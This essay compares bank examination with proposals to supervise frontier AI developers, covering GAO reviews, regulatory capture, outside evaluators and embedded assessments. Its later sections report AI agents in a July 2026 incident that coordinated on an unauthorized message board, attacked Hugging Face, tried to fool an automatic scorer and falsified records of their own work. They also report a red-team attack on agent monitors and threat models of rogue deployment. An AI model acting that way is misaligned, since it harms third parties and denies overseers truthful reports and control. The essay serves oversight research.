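GAO's *Bank Examination Quality* (1993) covers FDIC examinations of 11 open banks and 17 that had failed without the FDIC identifying them as problems. At eight of the open banks and 11 of the failed ones, the examination papers did not contain enough evidence to detect bad loans. Information about borrowers was often missing, out of date or unverified. GAO found no sign of a comprehensive review of controls at any of the 28 banks. FDIC officials rarely reviewed the examination papers, and they used state examinations to postpone their own without checking the quality of the state's work.

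The FDIC replied that its examiners were assessing loans properly but not writing everything down. That is plausible for some banks, but GAO also found papers in which examiners had clearly relied on old or incomplete data. GAO was bound to find bad examinations among banks that had failed unexpectedly, so its result for the open banks, which it chose at random, is more informative.

Federal Reserve examiners did better at reviewing loans. In a companion report, also called *Bank Examination Quality* (1993), GAO reviewed examinations of ten banks and found that examiners had generally read enough loans to be reasonably confident that managers had identified the serious problems. But the examiners did not systematically test the most important controls at any of the banks. At nine banks, they also had no sound basis for judging whether the bank had set aside enough for losses. They used industry-average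 loss rates, which could be badly wrong for a bank with unusually risky borrowers.

GAO wanted minimum procedures that every examiner had to follow, but the Federal Reserve thought examiners should decide how much control testing each bank needed. The agencies have since moved further toward discretion. The OCC, for example, dropped its fixed tasks for smaller banks in 2026. One drawback is that it becomes harder to tell whether an examiner neglected a check or deliberately skipped it.

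GAO's reviews describe examinations from before Congress required annual visits, so they are a poor guide to today's examiners. Later reviews have found narrower faults. In 2023 the FDIC's inspector general concluded that examinations sometimes missed the risks of government-guaranteed loans, partly because examiners lacked training and the agency shared information poorly. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Watchdog office faults FDIC bank exam oversight* (2023), the FDIC fully accepted 13 of the inspector general's 19 recommendations and partly accepted the other six. After Signature Bank failed that year, the inspector general also found that the FDIC had repeatedly been late in giving the bank its findings.

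### Capture and the revolving door

Regulatory capture is the tendency of an overseer to serve the interests of the firms it oversees. It can happen without bribes, because an examiner who spends years with the same managers may come to share their view of what is normal, and needs their cooperation to do the job. In 2009 a review led by the Columbia professor David Beim for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that the New York Fed's supervisors often deferred to the banks and were afraid to speak up.

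Capture is hard to measure because a captured examiner and a well-informed one can both conclude that a bank is fine. In the first version of their paper on state and federal examiners, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) wrote that capture by the industry could explain some of the differences in leniency between states. A year later, they found no support for corruption as an explanation, including examiners' hope of a job in banking, and attributed the leniency to state regulators' greater concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and money. A state examiner who goes easy on a bank to protect local jobs is still not independent, but a ban on taking jobs at banks would not help.

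In 2019 GAO concluded that the OCC could do more to address the risk of capture in its supervision of large banks. One weakness was how the OCC documented decisions. If an examination team drops a finding without recording why, nobody can tell later whether it did so because the evidence was weak or because the bank complained.

The best-known threat to independence is the revolving door, the movement of staff between agencies and industry. Agarwal, Morais and colleagues put the median salary of US financial examiners at about $80,000, and large banks and AI companies can pay much more. An examiner who wants a job at a bank might go easy on it. But an examiner might also be strict to show expertise, since a bank under pressure from its supervisors will pay for someone who understands them.

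There is evidence that examiners favor prospective employers, and also that firms hire them for their expertise. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Patent examiners decide one application at a time, often alone, so the effect may be weaker in bank examinations, which involve teams and superiors. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found that more bank regulators left for industry when enforcement was intense, which fits better with banks paying for expertise than with banks rewarding leniency. Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster found in 2017 that financial firms became less risky after hiring former regulators, perhaps because the new employees knew how to fix what examiners criticize.

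A ban on all such moves would therefore do some harm, and it would also make it harder for agencies to recruit people who know how a bank works, since those people could never go back to working at one.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Rotation prevents a bank from always having the same lenient or harsh examiner. It also exposes disagreement, since the gap between state and federal examiners could be measured only because they took turns. But Agarwal, Morais and colleagues point out that even random assignment only distributes errors fairly, because a bank can still draw a careless examiner. Their sample excludes banks without regular rotation, so they cannot tell whether rotation reduces capture. Rotation also loses knowledge, because each new team has to learn the bank. At Silicon Valley Bank, the new team hesitated to overrule the previous team's good ratings.

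Gopalan, Kalda and Manela found that banks took more risk after their supervisor's nearby office closed, according to Beyhaghi and colleagues. This is evidence against moving examiners farther away, even though distance might reduce their familiarity with the banks.

Under US law, people who have recently served as a bank's senior examiner face a cooling-off period of a year after leaving the agency, during which they can't work for that bank. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao studied a broader set of restrictions on federal employees that apply above a certain salary. An unusually large number of regulators earned just under that salary, apparently giving up pay to avoid the restrictions. So cooling-off rules affect people's plans, but people also find ways around them. A rule based on which firms someone examined would be harder to avoid than one based on salary.

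In a horizontal examination, one team can look at every firm, so differences between firms' results are less likely to come from differences between examiners. That is a good reason to use them, but none of these studies measures how much they improve accuracy. Horizontal examinations also cannot correct a standard that is too lenient for every firm, as ratings were during the financial crisis.

A second reviewer can catch mistakes before they reach the bank. Suppose a bank that deserves a rating of 2 has a 4.2% chance of getting a 3 from any one examiner, and a downgrade requires two examiners to agree independently. The chance of an undeserved downgrade falls to about 0.2%. But if each examiner recognizes 80% of the banks that deserve a 3, the two together will downgrade only 64% of them. A supervisor more worried about missed problems should instead investigate whenever either examiner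 is concerned.

This arithmetic works only if the second examiner reaches a judgment before seeing the first one's. The usual arrangement, in which a superior reads a finished report, is less independent, and Tarullo warns that layers of review make examiners cautious. An agency could directly measure how well its examiners agree by having two of them separately rate the same small set of files each year. Researchers have so far had to infer this agreement from rotation.

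Outside reviewers such as GAO and the inspectors general have a good record of finding weaknesses but a weaker one of getting agencies to correct them. GAO can recommend changes but cannot order them, and in 1993 the FDIC rejected most of GAO's proposals. Reviewers also need access to working papers that the public cannot see, and GAO complained that the FDIC did not keep its papers long enough for a systematic review.

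The best statistical evidence supports a less familiar remedy, limiting examiners' freedom in turning their observations into a rating. Examiners whose ratings departed furthest from what banks' accounts predicted were no better at forecasting trouble than their colleagues. Replacing examiners with a simple formula made forecasts worse, because examiners notice things that the accounts leave out. A revised version of the paper, *Weighted Noise* (2024), reports that more advanced machine-learning models beat the ratings at some narrow forecasting tasks but could not reproduce the examiners' overall assessments. The researchers therefore favor moderate limits on the weight of the most subjective components. Examiners would still judge each part of the bank but would have less freedom to decide how much each part counts. The researchers tested this idea on past ratings. No agency has yet tried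 it on some banks and not others to see whether examiners would adjust the component ratings to get the result they wanted.

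## Proposals to supervise AI developers as banks are supervised

Bank and insurance examiners mostly see AI at the banks and insurers that use it. Since 2023, legal scholars and AI researchers have proposed some form of examination for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Some proposals would create a public supervisor with powers like the OCC's, while others would rely on contracts or private examiners.

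### A public supervisor

Wills would start with a law forbidding certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Public servants would receive regular reports on the developer's activities, safety measures and test results, and could then ask for internal documents or observe meetings. They could also find out how a company uses its unreleased models.

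Wills expects supervisors to begin mildly, for instance by passing one developer's good safety practices on to the others. If they later found a serious danger, they could delay a release, require changes to a model or, in an extreme case, revoke the developer's licence. They could also influence the order in which a new capability spreads. For example, if a model were very good at finding flaws in hospital software, supervisors might let hospitals use it for two months before anyone else so they could repair the flaws.

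Supervision lets a government start learning before it knows what rules to write, but a company may not know in advance what it has to do. Wills's longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, therefore accepts supervision only if no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the danger of giving officials discretion, and supervision can achieve it. Wills thinks frontier AI meets all three conditions. The third is the hardest to establish before anyone has tried supervising AI developers.

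*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. Bank supervisors similarly examine the whole bank. A rule about released models would miss poor security at the developer or a dangerous model used only internally. Covering companies also avoids some of the variety in AI tools, uses and harms, which *Strategies for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Conti-Brown, Werbach and Coglianese, 2025) describes as the fundamental challenge in regulating AI risk. But this approach leaves the many businesses that use these models to other regulators.

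The most intensive version is dedicated continuous supervision, in which a permanent team of examiners follows one company all year, as at the largest US banks. On most days the team would read routine reports, such as alerts from the developer's own monitoring of its models. It would mainly judge how the developer manages risk, and investigate when something looked odd. If the developer reported that its new model was surprisingly bad at planning cyberattacks, the examiners might repeat the test on a version without safeguards and read the reasoning the model wrote while answering. They could do most of this remotely.

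Examination-based supervision is expensive per company, but only a handful of US companies train models at the frontier. Suppose a supervisor assigned 20 people to each of six developers and spent $500,000 a year on each person, including equipment and overheads. The total would be $60 million a year, about 1.5% of what the three federal banking agencies spend on supervision. If frontier capabilities became cheap enough for 100 companies to reproduce, the supervisor would need a lighter routine for most of them, as small banks have now.

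Conti-Brown and Werbach (2026) argued in The Wall Street Journal in May that bank supervision is the best framework for overseeing the most advanced AI labs, because banks too are "too dynamic for one-time approval" and tell supervisors things they could never safely publish. They proposed a new supervisor, which industry fees could fund. The Senate would confirm its leaders and the president could remove them, but its expert staff would have some protection from daily political pressure. They also developed the idea in a paper called *Supervising Risk*.

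*Experts Everywhere* (2026), a post on the blog A Plebe's Site that quotes these passages to attack them, objects that bank supervisors missed basic errors at the banks that failed in 2023. This is a fair warning about what examiners can miss, but a weaker argument against having examiners at all, since thrifts took more risk when their supervisors left Little Rock.

### An early warning system

Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, regulators concentrated on individual banks and had few tools to address risks building up across all of them. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) sees a similar gap in AI, where most safety tests cover one model at one company. Mehta proposes an early warning system for the models that developers use internally, which are often more capable than the ones they sell.

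A government clearinghouse would take reports from company staff, outside testers and government evaluators about dangerous capabilities, signs that a model was evading control, thefts and other security breaches, and hidden faults in a model's training. It would send each report to a standing group of specialists who already had a plan, such as cutting off the model's network access. If the same trick defeated the safeguards at two developers in one week, each company would see only its own incident, but the clearinghouse could recognize a shared weakness and warn the other developers.

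Mehta suggests that the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers US export controls, receive the reports and that CAISI assess them. Neither agency has the power to demand such reports, so the system would begin as a voluntary pilot.

The other half of the proposal imitates capital rules. A bank with riskier assets needs more capital, and a developer with riskier models would need stronger safeguards. Mehta estimates how much damage a misaligned model (one pursuing goals its developer did not intend) could do with a formula called effective compute-at-risk:

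ECAR = C × A × R

*C* is the computing power used in training, *A* is the model's autonomy and *R* is its reach into other systems. *A* and *R* run from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry. Suppose a model has a *C* of 100 and an *A* of 0.8. While it is in a test environment with an *R* of 0.05, its score is 4. If engineers then connect it to much of the company's software and *R* rises to 0.5, the score becomes 40, although nobody has retrained the model. The developer would then have to tighten its controls, for example by restricting the model's tools or commissioning an independent audit.

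The formula has a weakness because *A* and *R* compare each model with the industry's leader. If every developer doubled its models' autonomy, no model's *A* would change. Mehta would also tighten everyone's controls when the industry's combined score grew quickly, but that score would not reflect the shared increase either. Two other signals in the plan, tests for dangerous capabilities and progress on standard tasks for AI agents, would have to reveal it.

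A second measure counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make a model fail, giving more weight to independent testers and to those with better access. Full access to the model's internals counts as 1, while sending it questions through an ordinary interface counts as 0.2. Mehta presents these weights as placeholders. Suppose a developer reports 2,000 hours of testing and its own staff get an independence weight of 0.2:

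| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Hours counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's staff | 1,500 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 300 |
| Outside testers | 500 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 100 |
| Total | 2,000 | | | 400 |

Giving the outside testers full access would double the total to 800 without adding any hours of work. A third measure scores how consistently the model behaves safely under hostile prompts and in long tasks.

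Developers would have a strong incentive to make their own scores look better. Banks did this under capital rules by choosing favorable assumptions for their internal risk models. International regulators responded with a floor, which prevents a bank's own models from bringing its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the figure given by the standard method. Mehta proposes that developers disclose both their own ECAR and one calculated from standard tables, so that auditors could ask about any gap.

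### Supervision by contract

In September 2026, Anthropic promised outside evaluators the same access its employees have and cited bank supervision as a model. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) object in *Who Can Say No?* that the plan copies only supervisors' access to banks. A bank cannot stop paying a supervisor it disagrees with, and the supervisor can issue orders if warnings fail. An evaluator who can only inspect and publish is closer to an auditor than to a bank supervisor.

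They propose a supervisory team inside each developer, paid from a fund to which all participating companies contribute. A concern would go to a named senior person at the company, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The supervisor could halt a short, published list of actions:

- starting a training run above a stated size
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability
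- letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed test environment

A contract could create these powers without a new law. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined members when rumors spread about them, published its findings, and suspended or expelled those that failed the examination. Legislation later replaced this arrangement. Expulsion hurt a bank because it needed the other members to settle its customers' payments, whereas an AI developer could leave a supervisory contract and keep training its models.

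Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a company facing a halt to years of work could withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad. They want investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers to insist on supervision, but expect that supervising unwilling companies will eventually require a law. A developer that accepted the halts alone could also fall behind its rivals, so the halts would take effect only after an agreed number of developers had signed.

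For now, they ask developers only to publish some facts, including who can stop a release, how long each new generation of models took to build, and how long an independent team needed to complete a review defined in advance. If a developer finishes a model every five months and one team needs seven months to review each, the backlog grows by two months with every model.

The comparison can serve as a warning sign, but it doesn't measure safety, because a long review can still be a bad one. Each developer would therefore also announce what reviewers must finish before its next major step. Three of the paper's authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, but the paper's distinction between access and the power to stop something is still sound.

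### Private examiners

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments require AI companies to buy oversight from private regulators. The government would license these regulators, set the outcomes they must achieve and check their work, and the regulators would compete to find better methods.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary system in which private bodies, authorized and overseen by the government, would certify developers that opt in. In exchange, those developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This protection is a strong reason to join, but it shifts some of the losses from a certifier's mistakes onto victims. If the certifier overlooks a weak safeguard and a criminal exploits it, the victim may be unable to sue the developer.

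Miles Brundage and co-authors proposed in 2026 that independent auditors check frontier developers' safety and security claims at four levels of assurance. The lowest level is a time-limited examination of particular systems, and the highest is continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. These levels would make it harder for a developer to present a two-week review as equal to a year inside the company. But even an auditor with excellent access could only report problems, unless a law or contract set consequences for what the auditor found.

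The US government has considered a private AI regulator under government supervision. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body, already oversees US brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for a similar AI regulator that would also report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

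An article in Lawfare describes another version, a self-regulatory organization that would write and enforce rules against catastrophic AI risk. A supervisor in the Commerce Department, formed from part of CAISI, would oversee the organization. The article suggests that who sits on the organization's board may be the most consequential choice. If developers controlled the board, they could write rules they already met.

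Private examiners could pay market salaries, hire quickly and change their methods without waiting for officials to approve a new manual. They could also work in several countries. But they could not question staff under oath, demand documents from an unwilling company or impose a fine unless a law gave them those powers.

Competition between licensed examiners could also reward leniency. Suppose one examiner objects to one release in 10 and another to one in 50. Developers will prefer the second, and the government may struggle to tell whether that examiner is careless or has safer clients. An independent body could assign examiners to developers, but the examiners would then have less reason to compete. Each examiner would also see only its own clients. Mehta suggests that a government clearinghouse could combine reports from several private regulators, which would preserve a view of the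 whole industry.

### No agreed measure of safety

Banking and frontier AI development each have a small number of firms at the top. Banks and AI developers are also both complicated, change quickly and hold information they cannot publish, and both can badly harm people who never agreed to the risk. But bank examiners can use a capital ratio, and there is no equivalent measure for AI.

*Supervising what you cannot inspect* (Juneja and Sane, 2026) compares an AI model with a bank's old credit scorecard. The scorecard was a short list of factors with fixed weights, and an examiner could find the reason for each in the bank's documents. A company that rents an AI model has no such list, and the model keeps changing. Examining the developer would give a supervisor access to the people who change the model, but they may not be able to explain its answers either.

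Mehta adds that AI capability has no balance sheet whose figures must add up. Investors and lenders constantly reprice a bank's debts, but not the danger an AI developer poses.

One reply is that fixed rules need a good measure even more than supervision does, because a supervisor can combine test results, incident reports and interviews, then revise its view. Capital ratios are also less reliable than they look. Silicon Valley Bank reported comfortable ratios before it failed.

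But capital ratios also force supervisors to act, and good judgment does not replace that. A developer and its supervisor could still agree on narrower triggers, such as halting a release if a model gave novices working instructions for a biological weapon, without agreeing on how safe the model was overall. Broad scores are harder to defend. Mehta acknowledges that ratios and tiers could give an appearance of rigor and false assurance, and wants to test them in pilot exercises first. Until that happens, a supervisor should not relax any control because of a good score.

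Supervisors of AI would also have less time than bank supervisors. Mehta expects AI cycles to last weeks to quarters, while bank lending cycles last years. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers at OpenAI noticed unauthorized traffic from the company's AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Outside examiners might have needed even longer. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors spent 205 days on a memorandum without finishing it. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore allow a short emergency halt to give the supervisor time to investigate before settling the whole question. Only the independent body could extend the halt.

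### No insurance or orderly closure

When a US bank fails, deposit insurance protects most customers, and another bank often takes over their accounts within days. The authorities can therefore close a bank without ruining its customers. If a supervisor closed an AI developer, hospitals and businesses could lose a model they depended on, and thieves could keep using any copy they had stolen. Central banks can also lend to sound banks in a panic. Mehta points out that nothing comparable exists for a misaligned AI system that has already spread.

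This makes early action more important and closure a less credible threat. Closure also lacked credibility as a threat for the OCC in its first decades. An AI supervisor would need smaller steps, such as ordering a developer to withdraw one model or barring it from larger training runs, as the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing.

Mehta also wants developers to write plans for retiring or shutting down their models, like the "living wills" in which large banks plan their own closure. Writing such a plan might reveal that a payment system or a hospital had no substitute for a model. Examiners could then ask those customers to practice working without it.

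Governments can already stop some models without bank-style supervision. In June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Claims Journal reported that Silicon Valley leaders had complained that such moves were ad hoc. A supervisor who already knew the company might have found a narrower remedy or had better reasons for choosing the same one.

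Banks also get deposit insurance in return for examination, which helps them attract money. Developers would get permission to train large models under Wills's proposal and legal protection under Ball's. Without a benefit or a legal requirement, the companies most in need of supervision could decline it.

### Pay and security

AI companies can pay technical staff far more than government agencies pay examiners. Wills thinks some talented people would accept lower pay in return for public service and real authority. Industry fees could narrow the pay gap without using tax money. Spending another $200,000 a year on each of the 120 examiners in the example would cost $24 million annually, which is small for an industry that trains frontier models.

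Not every examiner would need to be able to build such a model. Bank examiners spend much of their time judging whether a bank manages its own risks properly, and people with experience in security, auditing or investigations could do similar work at an AI developer. The team would still need a few researchers who could tell when a test was too easy. Those are the people developers would most like to hire, and there is mixed evidence on whether job offers from banks make bank examiners lenient.

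Wills acknowledges that examiners' access creates a security risk. A Plebe's Site argues that AI software is too important to share with a government that has failed to stop Chinese cyber espionage and leaks by its employees. Examiners can reduce the risk by inspecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, at the developer's offices without copying them. Mehta's proposed reports to the clearinghouse would also leave out weights, user data and commercially sensitive details.

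But even these reports would describe weaknesses that developers had not yet repaired, so a thief who broke into the clearinghouse could learn about several companies at once. This risk comes with giving one body a view of the whole industry, and it is a reason to delete details once a developer has fixed the problem. However, examiners might also discover that a developer protects its weights badly. If the examiners' own access were limited, the benefit of that discovery would exceed the added risk.

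### Discretion and politics

Wills acknowledges that supervisors could use their discretion arbitrarily or block useful products. Mehta describes the more troubling possibility that a government could use safety reports to monitor companies' capabilities, force them to help intelligence services, demand secret ways into their models or punish those that lost political favor. A bank supervisor can also abuse its powers, but control of an AI developer could give a government new means of surveillance and persuasion.

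To limit this, Mehta proposes legal restrictions on how officials may use the reports, an oversight board with seats for AI companies and civil society, court review of major decisions, and a requirement that legislators periodically renew the system. The renewal matters because a less trustworthy government could later inherit the voluntary reporting system from its predecessor.

Protection for staff may not be enough. The Lawfare article argues that without truly independent agencies, a US supervisor's stance will always follow the party in power, wherever in government the supervisor sits. Conti-Brown and Werbach accept that the president could remove the supervisor's leaders, which keeps them accountable to an elected official but also exposes them to pressure. A private examiner is less exposed to that pressure, though a government that licenses it could threaten to withdraw the licence.

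A clear legal purpose would help with both abuse and neglect. An AI supervisor told only to "ensure safety" would have even more room to choose its own aims than bank supervisors have. A law could limit the supervisor to severe dangers such as attacks on infrastructure, help with biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems. It could also require written reasons for every halt and every decision not to act on a serious concern.

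### Models that cross borders

Bank supervision is mainly national, although large banks operate around the world. The Basel Committee, made up of central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, agrees on common standards, and each country's authorities apply them. Mehta proposes the same for AI, with the US, the EU and other governments recognizing one another's supervisors and using a common report format. Even agreement among just the US, the EU and a third major jurisdiction would make it harder for developers to avoid supervision by moving.

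Common standards would be less useful against a country that wanted its developers to gain an advantage by ignoring them. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that rivals have accepted inspections before, as when the United States and the Soviet Union opened missile sites to each other's inspectors under a 1987 agreement. AI models are harder to track than missiles, which inspectors can count, because a developer can secretly copy a model to another data center. An agreement on AI would need some way to check where large training runs take place.

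Customers and investors can apply pressure across borders without a treaty. For example, a hospital in Manchester could refuse to buy from any developer that lacked an outside supervisor, wherever the developer was based, but this pressure works only on developers that need such customers.

Bank-style supervision is hardest to apply to models with published weights, because anyone with suitable computers can run or alter them and examiners have no single company to visit. Examiners could inspect the developer before publication and the larger businesses that use the model afterwards, but the developer could not recall the copies even if ordered to.

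## Outside assessors inside AI companies

No US agency has a bank examiner's powers over an AI developer, but in 2026 some developers began inviting outside assessors into their companies. In a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Charnock and colleagues call this an embedded assessment, in which independent evaluators work inside the company, usually at its offices, with access close to that of its own staff.

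Earlier outside tests gave much less access. Evaluators usually sent questions to a model from their own offices shortly before its release. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), evaluators signed non-disclosure agreements and needed the company's written approval to publish. OpenAI also offered to pay them, but the payment did not depend on their results.

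### Three weeks at Anthropic

The first embedded assessment took place in March 2026. One employee of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. The employee found several previously unknown weaknesses.

This tested a control, as a bank examiner might test a lending check. It could reveal gaps in the monitoring, but one person looking at part of the system could not establish how much harmful activity the monitoring would catch.

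METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on the exercise, tests of models and information from several companies. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It judged that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, using tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work alone. Design mistakes made some exercises impossible. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat, noticed other agents at work, and began exchanging messages on a board that nobody had authorized.

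About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there by July 13, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that OpenAI took at least a week to realize its own models were responsible, and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then.

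OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to a research prototype that the company never intended to release, so a test tied to a release would not have covered it.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate. Two METR employees and one from Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July. OpenAI then invited them back twice in August, for two days each time. On the second visit, they ran more experiments and asked how OpenAI had assembled the data. On the third, they received a fuller set of records because they had pointed out gaps in the first set. They also learned on that visit that a word they had taken for a stage of the agents' project was the name of an agent. With only the original two days, they would have had less evidence and might have published the mistake.

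Access to the agents' written reasoning changed the explanation of the attack. Before the investigation, The Decoder reported that the agents were trying to steal the answers to the exercises. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

The investigators also found agents trying to falsify the records of their own work because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read them. About 7% of the evaluated transcripts contained at least one successful falsification, all on a small scale. A bank examiner can check whether a loan officer falsified a file by comparing it with the borrower's tax records. Examiners who sample AI agents' logs need a similar second source, such as a log that the agents cannot alter.

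### What the investigators could not examine

OpenAI limited the investigation to events between June 26 and July 13, which excluded earlier incidents during training and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure. It also excluded the company's internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat, although a bank examiner would want to know above all whether managers had found the cause and fixed it.

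According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not question the model involved or directly access data from the infrastructure. They worked from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI's 37-page report covers the whole episode, while the investigators' 91-page report covers a shorter period, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. Readers therefore have to rely on OpenAI and the advisers it hired, including the security company CrowdStrike, for information about the causes and repairs.

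The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. Their private report quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI allowed 30 such quotations in the public version. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted in the report.

METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also depends on good relations with AI companies, and it worried that a report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. METR stands by its conclusions but disclosed that these concerns affected judgment calls during drafting and redaction. Bank examiners may also want good relations with a bank's managers, but they can return without an invitation.

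### The September pledges

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators desks, badges and access to the company's training and safety procedures. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) reports that the evaluators could publish key findings on risks, incidents and the access they had received, without editorial control by Anthropic. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed more general support.

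Six days later more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter sets five conditions:

- Evaluators must be independent and keep editorial control. The company must not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings.
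- Companies should use several organizations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings and access, and be able to speak to the company's board without a filter. Companies may redact only to protect a few critical interests, such as security and privacy, and only within a time limit.
- Companies must not retaliate over unflattering conclusions, for example by suing. Evaluators also need funding that will survive such a dispute.
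- Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees who do similar work, including private conversations with staff.

The fourth condition addresses a weakness of any arrangement that depends on a company's invitation. A promise not to sue the evaluator is easy to write into a contract, but the company can also retaliate by not renewing the contract. The letter proposes secure funding, which would keep the evaluator in business but would not preserve its access to the company.

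### GovAI's seven questions

Charnock and colleagues describe seven choices that a developer and its evaluators have to make, and recommend an answer to each.

| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, restrictions on those agents, or whether models behave as intended | At least all three |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff and documents | All of these, on the same terms as employees who do similar work |
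| How long does the assessment last? | A fixed period, a flexible period or continuously | Continuously |
| When does it take place? | When the developer chooses, at intervals, after certain events or unannounced | Ongoing, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms govern it? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agreed before the work begins |
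| What does the public learn? | Nothing, that a review took place, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board or a government body | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body |

If a developer refuses a request for information, it should give the evaluators a specific reason, and the same applies to redactions. The developer could remove sensitive details from the evaluators' report but not a conclusion it disliked, and the evaluators would tell readers if a deletion mattered.

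The recommendation on escalation imitates part of what happens after a bank receives a matter requiring attention. One senior employee would be formally responsible for responding. The developer would publish which recommendations it accepted, with a plan for carrying them out, and report its progress. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to a body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic on behalf of its public mission. Unlike a bank, the developer could reject a recommendation without penalty, but would have to do so publicly.

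Charnock and colleagues think that particularly serious concerns should go to a government body if everything else fails. They present their recommendations as a starting point. Two short assessments support the claim that this kind of work is possible and can find real faults, but they cannot show whether quarterly reports or a permanent team would make a developer safer.

### OpenAI's four assessors

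OpenAI published its own priorities and principles for outside assessors on September 22. One principle gives the company time to fix a problem before anyone publishes it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay makes sense for an unfixed security hole, because publishing it could help an attacker, but it makes less sense for a finding that managers ignored a warning.

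On November 16 the company named its first four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | Main subject | Published length or scope |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehavior during training, and the systems meant to detect it | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far |
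| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behavior | Six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Researchers embedded with OpenAI's staff |

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior scores well. METR will examine one training run for harmful habits that the model may have picked up this way and that OpenAI's tests missed. It can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to another METR assessment of its monitoring.

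Apollo Research will test four claims: that training did not reward models for undermining human control, that tough tests do not provoke such behavior, that models have not attempted it when used inside the company, and that their written reasoning would reveal an attempt (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026; terms quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). An examiner can test claims like these because they are specific enough to be proven false, unlike the claim that "the model is safe."

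If all six people work full time, Apollo will spend about 4,000 hours at OpenAI. That is far more than anyone spent on the two earlier assessments, but only about a fifth of the time the Federal Reserve spent on Silicon Valley Bank in 2022.

### Redaction and interviews

Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and one on the other three claims. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but may not request a deletion merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the deletions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them. Apollo therefore has more freedom than evaluators had in 2025, when they needed OpenAI's approval to publish.

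The rules on interviews are stricter. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from the logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI when an employee is mistaken or repeats a rumor. But some facts leave no record, such as a manager's spoken instruction not to investigate, and OpenAI could keep those out of the report by declining to confirm them.

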